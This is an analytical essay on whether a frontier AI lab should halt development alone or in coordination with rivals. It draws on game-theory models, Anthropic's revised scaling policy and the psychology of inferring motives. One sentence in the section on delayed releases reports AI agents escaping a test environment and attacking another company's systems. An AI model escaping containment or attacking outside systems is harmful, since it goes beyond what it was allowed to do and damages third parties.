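# Stopping alone or stopping together: how a halt in AI development is judged

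## What it means for an AI lab to stop, and why its reasons are disputed

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Some people who build these models think the work could end in catastrophe. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A lab whose leaders share that fear can carry on, stop alone, or try to get its rivals to stop as well.

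Michael Dickens (2026), in *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a forum post of 15 June, argued that a frontier company, and any one would do, should stop alone. It would announce that it did not know how to make powerful AI safe and did not want to build the thing that kills everyone, and then it would close. Safety-minded developers usually answer that this would be pointless because someone else will build the technology instead. Dickens thought that answer ignored how people would react. He argued that a company giving up a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars would show governments that the talk of extinction was serious. It would also hint to rivals that coordination was possible, since at least three AI companies have said, roughly, that they might prefer to slow down but the others would keep going. He wrote that a shutdown would probably not bring the other labs into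 line or produce sane regulation, but that it was still better than racing ahead with some safety research on the side.

Readers raised two doubts. One was that many people would not hear a warning, but would conclude that the company knew it could not win the race and was making excuses. David T, a commenter on the post, expected that if any lab other than OpenAI or Anthropic stopped, most people would hear "loss making entities coming up with elaborate excuses" as the AI bubble began to burst. Another commenter replied that people would also notice that investors value these companies in the billions. That is fair, but a valuation reflects what investors expect, and managers may know before investors do that the next model has disappointed.

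The other doubt was about the message to rivals. If coordination is possible, why did the company stop alone? A lab that thought its rivals could be persuaded had good reason to persuade them first and keep its place in the meantime. If it tried and failed, its closure is poor evidence that coordination can work. If it never tried, people will wonder what else was behind the decision. (One reader's answer was that a lone sacrifice might give the other labs a point to rally around.)

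### From a delayed release to a closed company

A lab can stop in several ways, some much more drastic than others. The mildest is to train a model but delay its public release. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Only about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, had access at first, and about 150 had it by early June, according to *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis from a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. A week later Anthropic released two newer models.

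A lab that delays a release gives up some revenue but continues development, and the delay does nothing to prevent accidents inside the lab. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that as models improve, "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also grow", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. It had experienced such an accident the month before, when about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an internal OpenAI research model, escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

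A partial training pause affects models that are not finished yet. The lab stops some kinds of training, or some training runs, and continues with the rest, as OpenAI did for two weeks that August. The pause is meant to be temporary, and the lab keeps its staff, computers and plans while losing mainly time.

A lab could also stop frontier training without setting a date to restart. Several of Dickens's commenters preferred this to closure. One of them, Aleksei Khvostov, proposed that a lab publicly freeze new frontier runs, keep serving its existing models, and shift a large amount of money and people into safety research, evaluations and outside audits. He thought this would keep the lab's safety staff together and make the public less likely to mistake the decision for a financial failure. Another, Ozzie Gooen, guessed that closing one of these companies might destroy a trillion dollars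 of value, even though the risky frontier work might be only a portion of what it does. The weakness of a freeze is that the company could reverse it. It would still have everything it needs to resume training, and its reasons to do so would get stronger as rivals released better models and customers left.

A shutdown is any lone halt in which a company permanently ends its frontier work, and its most severe form is closing the whole company. No frontier lab has done this, but much smaller firms have. *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (Sage Lazzaro, 2025) describes Yara AI, a start-up with less than $1 million in funds and users in the low thousands. Its founders, Joe Braidwood and the clinical psychologist Richard Stott, discontinued the product in November 2025 and cancelled a planned subscription service. Braidwood wrote that AI becomes dangerous the moment someone in crisis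 reaches out to it. Yara had built its app on models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, so its closure took a product off the market but did not affect the underlying models.

### Alone, on condition, or together

Each of these acts short of closure can also be subject to different conditions. A lone halt does not depend on what anyone else does. A conditional pledge is a promise to stop if named others stop too. In coordinated pausing, several developers stop or slow down under a shared rule, set by agreement among them or by law.

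Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on the prospect of AI systems that design their own successors, granted that one lab could pause immediately but held that this "accomplishes much less" because it would change little beyond who leads the race. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that everyone could verify. The same essay called training runs far easier to conceal than missile silos, so that condition may go unmet for years. If every lab makes the same promise, they can all keep training without breaking it.

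The essay's conditions for a coordinated pause were demanding. Well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same terms, check on one another, and agree in advance what would start the pause, what would end it, and who would decide.

Partly for that reason, much of the industry's talk in 2026 turned to "pacing", or slowing selected work without a full stop. The word spread with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research, and noted that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a similarly named plan, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX backed his call the same day. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *AI Pacing Agreements*,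 stressed that he was not asking for a moratorium. The plan does include a full pause, but as the most difficult of several possible international agreements. The easiest, DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility* explained, would ban plainly dangerous uses such as making biological weapons.

A single plan can include both unilateral and joint action. Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company with staff-like access, without waiting for others to do the same. This seems to be the only step the company has committed to taking alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document Anthropic filed for prospective shareholders, concludes that the company will not do the rest of the pacing on its own.

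Joint proposals seem to avoid both doubts about Dickens's plan, since nobody drops out of the race or acts alone, but they raise another about motive. A lab that asks everyone to stop looks as if it is ahead and wants to stay there, whereas stopping alone makes it look as if it is losing. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public three days before its June essay. Fudan University collected harsher readings. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, argued that the company wanted government intervention to protect its own position, and Holger Mueller, a technology analyst, wondered whether the aim was to freeze the market or slow competitors.

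### Who has to judge, and what it costs to be wrong

Six groups have a practical interest in reading the motive correctly.

- Rival labs need to know whether the company found a danger that their own models share, or just ran into trouble that leaves its customers and researchers free to poach.
- Investors who mistake a safety halt for a failing business may sell a sound company too cheaply, and those who make the opposite mistake will hold on to a bad one. The sums are large: both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public when OpenAI paused, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted.
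- Employees have to decide whether to stay, and a researcher who wrongly takes the halt for a cover story may carry the same work to a competitor.
- The lab's own government can miss a real warning or write rules on the strength of a false one, and in Washington the fear of losing ground weighs heavily. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," said Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).
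- Foreign states could fall behind by slowing down in response to a ruse, or prolong a dangerous race by dismissing a halt that was genuine.
- The public, as voters, can end up backing rules that mainly shelter one company, or shrug off a danger that would fall on them.

These groups have different evidence. Employees may know how the last training run went, which is close to the best evidence there is, but many of them also own part of the company. They can also act on their views, as when staff pressure helped bring Sam Altman back after OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023. Foreign governments know much less. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* asked whether Washington would accept a freeze when it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it. A government in that position is unsure whether the halt has happened, so the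 motive is a secondary worry.

### Motive, belief and risk

People who argue about a halt often conflate three questions: whether the motive was safety, whether others will believe it was, and whether the halt reduces risk. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

The people who decide to stop can have mixed motives. Yara ran out of money in July 2025, and in August Illinois banned the use of AI for therapy, which made fundraising harder. Braidwood told Lazzaro that a venture capital fund had been interested, but that he was reluctant to pitch to it because he could not do so in good conscience. If so, the worry about safety was part of the reason the money was short, and the two causes can't be neatly separated. Outsiders have mostly his word for this, and the sequence of events also looks like a business failure with a noble explanation added later. Braidwood gave away some of the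 company's safety technology afterwards, which fits his account, but he also started a new venture in AI safety, for which the story is good publicity.

People may doubt a lab that is sincere about why it stopped, or believe one that isn't. After OpenAI's August pause, Liu Xiaojie (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that some internet users suspected "paused for safety" would become the stock explanation for training runs that had gone badly. It is hard to tell from outside the company whether a run was paused for safety or because it was going badly, so users could suspect this without evidence against OpenAI in particular.

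Many people, it seems, would welcome a halt but doubt whoever announced it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reported in September 2026, 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be bad. In a Quinnipiac poll, which El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* covered, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Observers could also believe that a lab's founders were sincere and still think they were wrong, or even that they had lost their minds. One of Dickens's commenters expected a backlash intense enough to turn technology executives, researchers and pro-business politicians against AI safety as a cause.

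A lab's reason for stopping doesn't settle whether the halt reduces risk. If a lab stops because its latest model flopped but says it was for safety, it has still stopped training. Stopping from pure conviction, meanwhile, may leave the field to less careful competitors. Anthropic saw this danger in a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, a single lab's pause would accomplish little. Dickens weighed it differently, mainly because he thought the labs' own safety research was doing little to reduce the danger, which meant that little would be lost by pausing.

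A halt can reduce risk in two ways, and the dispute over the lab's reasons affects only one of them. The first is direct: one fewer developer is advancing the frontier, whatever anyone thinks of the motive. The second is the halt's influence on governments and rivals, which depends on whether they take it as evidence of danger. Dickens's case relies heavily on this second effect, and Khvostov called the emphasis on shutdown as a signal the strongest part of the post. It is also the part most vulnerable to the charge of making excuses, because if governments and rivals decide that the company was simply losing, they have no reason to change course, however sincere its founders were.

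## What a lab loses by stopping alone, and what it changes

A lab that stops alone loses revenue, researchers and influence over how others build the technology. Whether anyone is safer as a result depends on what its rivals do next. Much of the disagreement over stopping alone is about which of two simple models from game theory describes the labs' situation.

### Two games that look alike

Suppose there are only two labs, and each must choose whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one lab's payoffs, and the rival's are the same. These illustrative numbers represent everything the lab cares about, from profit to the survival of its staff.

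| The lab's choice | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race, when racing alone is worth 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Race, when racing alone is worth 2 | 2 | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 4, this is the prisoner's dilemma. Let p be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing earns the lab 3p on average, because it gets 3 if the rival pauses and nothing otherwise. Racing earns 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average, so it is better by 1 whatever the value of p. The rival makes the same calculation, so both labs race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

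If racing alone is worth only 2, the labs are in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. Racing now earns 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, while pausing earns 3p, so pausing is better when p is greater than one half. Neither lab would do better by leaving a joint pause or a joint race on its own.

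The 50% threshold depends on these particular numbers. In general, the threshold is what a lab loses by pausing while its rival races, divided by the sum of that loss and what it gains by joining a pause instead of racing alone. Here both are 1, which gives one half. If pausing alone left the lab with −1 instead of 0, the threshold would rise to two thirds. More rivals also raise it. If four rivals decide independently and any one of them can spoil the pause by racing, each must be about 84% likely to pause for the lab to have an even chance that all of them will.

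A lone halt affects the rival differently in the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival keeps racing and its payoff rises from 1 to 4. In the assurance game, a rival that sees the lab stop can get 3 by stopping too and only 2 by racing, so it should stop. Michael Dickens's hope that a shutdown would encourage other labs to coordinate makes sense in the assurance game but makes very little sense in the prisoner's dilemma. Even in the assurance game, the rival has to believe that the halt will last.

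### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who opposes a pause, argued in 2024 that an arms control deal on superhuman AI would be extremely unstable, because each side could easily break out of it and would gain a lot by doing so.

Others, including the researcher Katja Grace, have long disputed the comparison with a nuclear arms race. They argue that a country gains an advantage over its neighbours if it alone builds nuclear weapons, but a lab that alone builds superhuman AI and loses control of it suffers the same catastrophe as everyone else.

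Suppose a joint pause is worth 0, winning the race with a safe system is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −9. If the chance of catastrophe is q, racing alone is worth (1 − q) − 9q, or 1 − 10q. That is negative when q is above 10%, so a lab that expects its rival to pause does better by pausing too. The cutoff depends on how bad catastrophe is relative to how good winning is. If they are equally large, q has to exceed 50%, but if catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, q only has to exceed 1%. The estimate of more than 10% from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger would be above the cutoff in the first example.

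Pausing while the rival races is still a poor choice. Suppose q is 20%, each racing lab is equally likely to win, and losing to a rival with a safe system counts as −1. If both race, each lab expects −1.8. A lab that pauses alone expects −2.6, because it faces the same risk of catastrophe and has no chance of winning. A lab that races alone expects −1. This is an assurance game, and pausing is the better choice once the rival is at least 44% likely to pause.

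The argument shows that a race to build something dangerous need not be a prisoner's dilemma. It is weaker support for the claim that the actual labs are in an assurance game, because each lab acts on its own estimate of the risk. A lab that puts the risk at 5% values racing alone at 0.5, which is better than a joint pause, so it will race whatever the others do. The more worried labs then do best by racing too, so one optimistic lab is enough to keep them all racing, even if most of the people involved would rather stop.

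At least one leading figure seems to be an optimist in this sense. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. The belief in safety lowers q, and the benefits make winning more valuable, so both push the game towards a prisoner's dilemma. The fear of authoritarian states instead makes losing worse. If losing the race counts as −5 instead of −1 in the example above, the game is still an assurance game, but the rival has to be about 71% likely to pause before pausing is worthwhile. A lab with that fear could sincerely want a joint halt and still refuse to go first.

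The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, but whether a lab should stop alone can depend on how much competition erodes safety. If competition makes both labs careless and raises the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 30%, racing together is worth −2.7. That is slightly worse than the −2.6 from pausing alone, so a lab should stop even if it is certain that its rival won't.

### What happens to risk when one team leaves

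*Racing to the precipice*, a 2013 paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. The first one built settles the outcome for all the teams. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

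A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad to them as a disaster.

In a Nash equilibrium, no team can do better by changing its own safety level. Suppose teams know nobody's capability, including their own, and all have safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning is worth e × s more to it than watching a rival win. But the cut also makes the team's own victory more dangerous, which matters in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(ne), which is the equilibrium unless it is above 1, in which case the equilibrium is full safety.

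More teams therefore mean more risk. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three, 75% with four and 80% with five. On these numbers, one team's departure lowers the risk by about 17 percentage points in a field of three, but by only 5 in a field of five.

The result changes if the teams know one another's capabilities. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1. The paper calls it surprising that this extra knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The risk now depends more on which team leaves than on how many remain. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, with e at 1. The lead is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the second team quits, the lead grows to 0.3 and the risk falls to 70%. If the third team quits,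 the risk stays at 80%. If the leader quits, the lead among the remaining teams is only 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%.

The danger rises in that last case because the remaining teams are so close together. A leading lab could cite the case to defend staying in the race, but if its followers were further apart, leaving could lower the risk. The rise in danger doesn't depend on the other teams being more reckless, since every team in the model has the same preferences. The model also leaves out time, so it doesn't count the benefit of a delay that allows more safety research, and it leaves out how governments might react when a lab quits.

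### If we don't build it, someone else will

Labs usually answer Dickens by saying that someone else will build the technology anyway. This answer assumes that some developers are more careful than others, a difference the model leaves out, so a careful lab that stops may give up its place to a careless one. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

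Even if that is right, the benefit of staying can be small. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful lab wins the race and 20% if any other lab does, and the careful lab has a one in four chance of winning. Its presence then reduces the overall risk from 20% to 17.5%. If it also speeds up the race, and that adds more than 2.5 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the world would be safer without it. People who defend the labs tend to compare 10% with 20%, which ignores the careful lab's three in four chance of losing.

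There is good reason to think a leading lab speeds up the others. OpenAI's o1 showed in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length before answering works very well, and competitors had models of the same kind within months. Amodei acknowledged the problem in his essay, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

He thinks a frontier lab more than makes up for this through what he calls a race to the top, in which the lab shows that responsible practices are possible and competition forces others to copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. A lab that shut down would lose this influence and its access to frontier models for safety research.

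It is less clear that a lab that merely fell behind would lose its influence on other labs. In a list of complaints reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the advocate Nathan Calvin attributed to Anthropic the comment that "you can't do safety from second place". But Amodei wrote in a footnote to his essay that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz responded in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that if a lab can pull others upward from second place, it has less reason to race for first. It would also lose less by pausing for a few months.

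### How Anthropic promised to pause and then withdrew the promise

Anthropic once had a policy of stopping whether or not others did. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by Williams and Freund that the research organisation GovAI published. The policy consisted of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place.

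Anthropic would therefore have to stop if the safeguards weren't ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. That sentence didn't make the pause depend on what competitors were doing.

However, the 2023 version had an escape clause. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. The clause in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. If another developer passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own. It would then also press the US government to act. Williams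 and Freund conclude that all the commitments were conditional in principle, although many people took the promise to pause as binding and Anthropic didn't correct them.

On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise. It kept its existing safeguards but moved more demanding ones, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally," Anthropic wrote in the new policy. In place of the promise, it offered a public roadmap of safety goals, which it said were not hard commitments, and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

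The main reason Anthropic gave was that the overall risk depends on every developer. If one paused to put safeguards in place while others moved ahead without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

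Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce clear evidence of danger, which it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act. But the thresholds turned out to be vague. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though these results weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The US government had meanwhile shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic might also eventually need some safeguards that no company could put in place alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, had described its own highest security standard as "currently not possible".

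Williams and Freund also mention that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to decide it hadn't crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force a very expensive pause.

These difficulties are real, and the point about incentives is strong, but the argument about who sets the pace is weaker. Anthropic admitted that the situation it described "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before finding out what a pause would do. The argument also relies on the assumption that rivals and governments would carry on regardless. Anthropic had evidence that its safeguards and test results had done little to move governments, but a leading lab halting its training would be far more dramatic than an announcement about better safeguards. Williams and Freund thought a pause could have prompted action on the collective problem that Anthropic cited, though they had also doubted that Anthropic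 would ever pause.

### What the policy still promises about delay

The new policy does contain some promises to delay, in an appendix on competitors. Appendix A of version 3.0 sets out three scenarios.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model or will imminently develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
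- **Competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and will delay until it can.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but will not necessarily delay.

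In terms of the payoff table, Anthropic has promised to pause only where pausing alone would lose it little or where it wouldn't be alone. If it is level with a careless rival, or behind one, nothing in the appendix requires it to stop. Its promise for when it is ahead closely resembles the leader's behaviour in *Racing to the precipice*, where a team takes as much care as its lead allows. This is better than rushing on regardless, but the protection lasts only as long as the lead, and Anthropic decides when the lead has ended.

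The promise has survived four revisions. In April 2026, after readers asked for clarification, Anthropic specified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, as it always had been. By July, the appendix to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) included a statement of intent that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the scenarios don't cover.

Whether the promise applies soon became a practical question. For AI research, a highly capable model was originally one that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and Anthropic has since refined this into a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, and did not consider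 its newest released model to have met it. So Anthropic may well be close to meeting the first half of the condition. The second half, which requires clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, looks much harder to meet. Later that month Amodei noted that only a few months often separate the leading US companies, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur, 2026). With a gap that small, Anthropic could hardly have such evidence.

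### A broken promise or an honest correction

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), gave Anthropic credit for announcing in advance that it would not keep its commitments, but he thought it had "importantly broke[n] promises" that people had relied on, making it harder for labs and governments to trust one another in future. In an assurance game, a lab benefits from pausing only when it is confident enough that its rival will pause too. If Mowshowitz is right, a rival's public promise now gives a lab less reason for that confidence than it did before.

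Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of the new version, answered this kind of criticism in advance in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". The escape clause supports his reading of the policy's text. But the clause had begun as an exception for extreme emergencies, and a company that benefits from looking bound is partly responsible for that impression.

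Williams and Freund were at first critical of Anthropic's decision to drop the promise, but ended up mostly in favour. They thought dropping it openly was better than keeping it and falling behind, or keeping it on paper and then using the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding. They worried, however, that other companies would use the decision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering any new transparency. They also thought Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation, since by its own logic nothing else could solve the problem.

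The harshest criticism came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026), organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accused the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its safety branding to attract investors and staff while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organisers cited Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

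"Quietly" is unfair to the February change, which Anthropic announced on its website with a long explanation. It would better describe November's threshold decision, since Zinner found no announcement of that outside the filing. The signatures are also hard to read as support for a lone halt. The signers included Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and organisers from the campaign group PauseAI, but also Guillaume Verdon, the founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. They could agree that Anthropic's reputation was undeserved without agreeing that the company should have stopped.

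Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). But Amodei had already answered similar charges from Calvin, including the abandoned commitments. Mowshowitz reported that Amodei listed choices that had hurt the company, including delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and a clash with the US defence department. Those choices are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for its principles, but they don't show that it would stop training while its rivals continued.

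Amodei published his essay at the end of November, along with news that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. He wrote that the company had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that if it ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". This amounts to a new promise to stop alone, but it has no threshold, and nobody outside the company can say when it applies.

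## How observers infer a motive from a halt

If Anthropic stopped developing AI, outsiders would have to infer its motive from the halt and the explanation given for it. Bayes' rule describes how to make this kind of inference, but people follow it only loosely, and psychologists have studied their errors for decades.

### One halt, three conclusions

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. For a halt, the rule is:

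odds of a safety motive after the halt = odds before it × (chance that a safety-driven lab halts ÷ chance that a self-interested lab halts)

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab is safety-driven (odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43), and that a safety-driven lab has a 10% chance of halting in a given year. These numbers are illustrative. If the lab halts, the observer's new estimate depends on how often a self-interested lab would also halt.

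A self-interested leader has a lot to lose by halting, so it might halt only 1% of the time. The ratio is then 10, the odds rise to 4.3, and the observer should be about 81% confident that the motive was safety. A self-interested laggard has less to lose. If it halts 10% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the observer's confidence stays at 30%. If it halts 20% of the time, perhaps because halting lets it quit a race it is losing without embarrassment, the ratio is one half and confidence falls to about 18%, so the observer trusts the lab less than before it halted.

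The starting belief matters as well.

| Belief in a safety motive before the halt | If a self-interested lab halts 1% of the time | If 10% | If 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 5% | 3% |
| 30% | 81% | 30% | 18% |
| 60% | 94% | 60% | 43% |

Two people can watch the same halt, reason correctly, and end up 3% and 94% confident that the lab wasn't acting out of self-interest. A deep sceptic who is sure that the lab was winning should end up slightly more convinced of this than a moderate who thinks a self-interested lab would have been just as likely to stop. So establishing where the lab stood in the race can be more useful than arguing about its founders' characters.

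Outsiders often don't know whether a lab was leading or behind when it halted. If a self-interested lab halts 1% of the time when leading and 20% of the time when behind, an observer who thinks the two positions are equally likely will expect it to halt 10.5% of the time. Seeing a halt then moves the observer's belief about the motive only from 30% to 29%, until someone finds out how the lab's last model turned out.

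Dickens's argument depends on the left-hand column being right, because he assumes that a company would almost never give up such a valuable business for selfish reasons. The commenter who expected people to hear excuses was in effect proposing the right-hand column. Neither can know the true rate, because there has been no frontier shutdown to learn from.

The rule also applies to labs that don't halt. If observers start with a 30% belief that the leading lab is motivated by safety, and a self-interested leader would halt 1% of the time, a year without a halt lowers that belief only to 28%, because even safety-driven labs rarely stop. A lab that keeps racing therefore loses very little credibility.

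### From the act to the person

In 1965, Edward Jones and Keith Davis published an influential attribution theory, a psychological account of how people explain behaviour. It describes how an observer infers a lasting trait or intention that matches what someone did, which they called a correspondent inference. The observer considers whether the person chose freely, what the act achieved that the alternatives would not have, and whether most people would have wanted those results anyway. The observer learns little about a person from an act that almost anyone would have chosen.

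By this standard, a leading lab that stopped training in a good year would reveal a lot about its motive. It would have chosen freely, its investors would hate the result, and the halt would have few apparent effects besides reducing dangerous work. A lab that stopped just after a failed funding round would reveal much less. This reasoning is close to Bayes' rule, since a halt is stronger evidence of a motive other than self-interest when few self-interested labs would choose it.

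In the early 1970s, Harold Kelley added the discounting principle, which is that people trust one explanation of an act less when another would also explain it. He paired it with the augmentation principle, under which people trust an explanation more when the act happened despite something that should have prevented it, such as a large sacrifice.

Observers are often right to discount one motive for a halt when they learn of another. Suppose that a lab halts if and only if it has found a serious danger or its latest training run has failed, and that each has an independent 10% chance. The chance of at least one is 19%, so when the lab halts, the chance that it found a danger rises from 10% to 10/19, or about 53%. If someone then leaks that the run failed, the chance of danger should drop back to 10%, because the failure is enough to explain the halt. If the leak is instead that the run went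 well, the chance should rise to 100%.

In this example, discounting never takes belief below where it started. The failed run makes the halt useless as evidence of danger, but it is not evidence of safety. Someone who hears about the failure and decides that there was never any danger has gone too far. (There is one decent excuse for this. A run that fails may leave a weaker model, and weaker models are usually less dangerous, so the two causes may not be independent.)

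In experiments, people often discount too little. In a 1967 study, Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Some students were told that the writer had chosen which side to take, and others that the side was assigned. They estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 to 70, where higher numbers meant more favourable to Castro. Students who knew the side was assigned put the writers of favourable essays at about 44 and the writers of hostile ones at about 23. If they had treated the assignment as a full explanation for the essays, the two numbers should have been the same.

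This tendency to read character into behaviour that the situation could explain is the correspondence bias. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) list more than a dozen experiments that reproduced the result, and quote Jones's own description of it as "a candidate for the most robust and repeatable finding in social psychology". It is less clear how much of the tendency is an error. A student who loathed Castro might have written a feeble essay in his favour or refused the task, so even an assigned essay is some evidence of attitude, though weak. A reader applying Bayes' rule would therefore rate the attitudes of the two groups of writers differently, though perhaps not by 21 points.

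Labs would have little to worry about if the correspondence bias alone determined how people judge a halt. People would see a lab stop and conclude that it was cautious, even if a regulator had forced it to.

### What suspicion changes

Steven Fein, James Hilton and Dale Miller thought that the kind of alternative explanation matters, and tested this in three studies published in 1990. Like the readers of the Castro essays, participants who learned that a person had been instructed to behave as he did still drew conclusions about him that matched his behaviour. Other participants had reason to suspect an ulterior motive: that he might be trying to ingratiate himself in the first study, or to avoid a job he didn't want in the second. They resisted the correspondence bias. In the third study, suspicious participants were still willing to draw conclusions about character in general, so they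 hadn't just given up on judging anyone.

This is a clear and strange departure from Bayes' rule. An instruction explains an action almost completely, since most people who are told to do something harmless will do it. A possible wish to please someone is a weaker explanation, because many people in the same position wouldn't bother. Under Bayes' rule, participants should therefore have discounted more after the instruction, but they discounted more after the hint of a motive.

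A lab that may be escaping a race it can't win is in roughly the same position as the man who may have been dodging an unwanted job. If the result carries over to labs, a rumour about a disappointing model would damage a lab's reputation for caution more than a court order to stop, even though the order leaves it less choice. But it's a guess that the result carries over, because participants judged one man on a few facts supplied by the experimenters, whereas a company has thousands of staff and a long public record.

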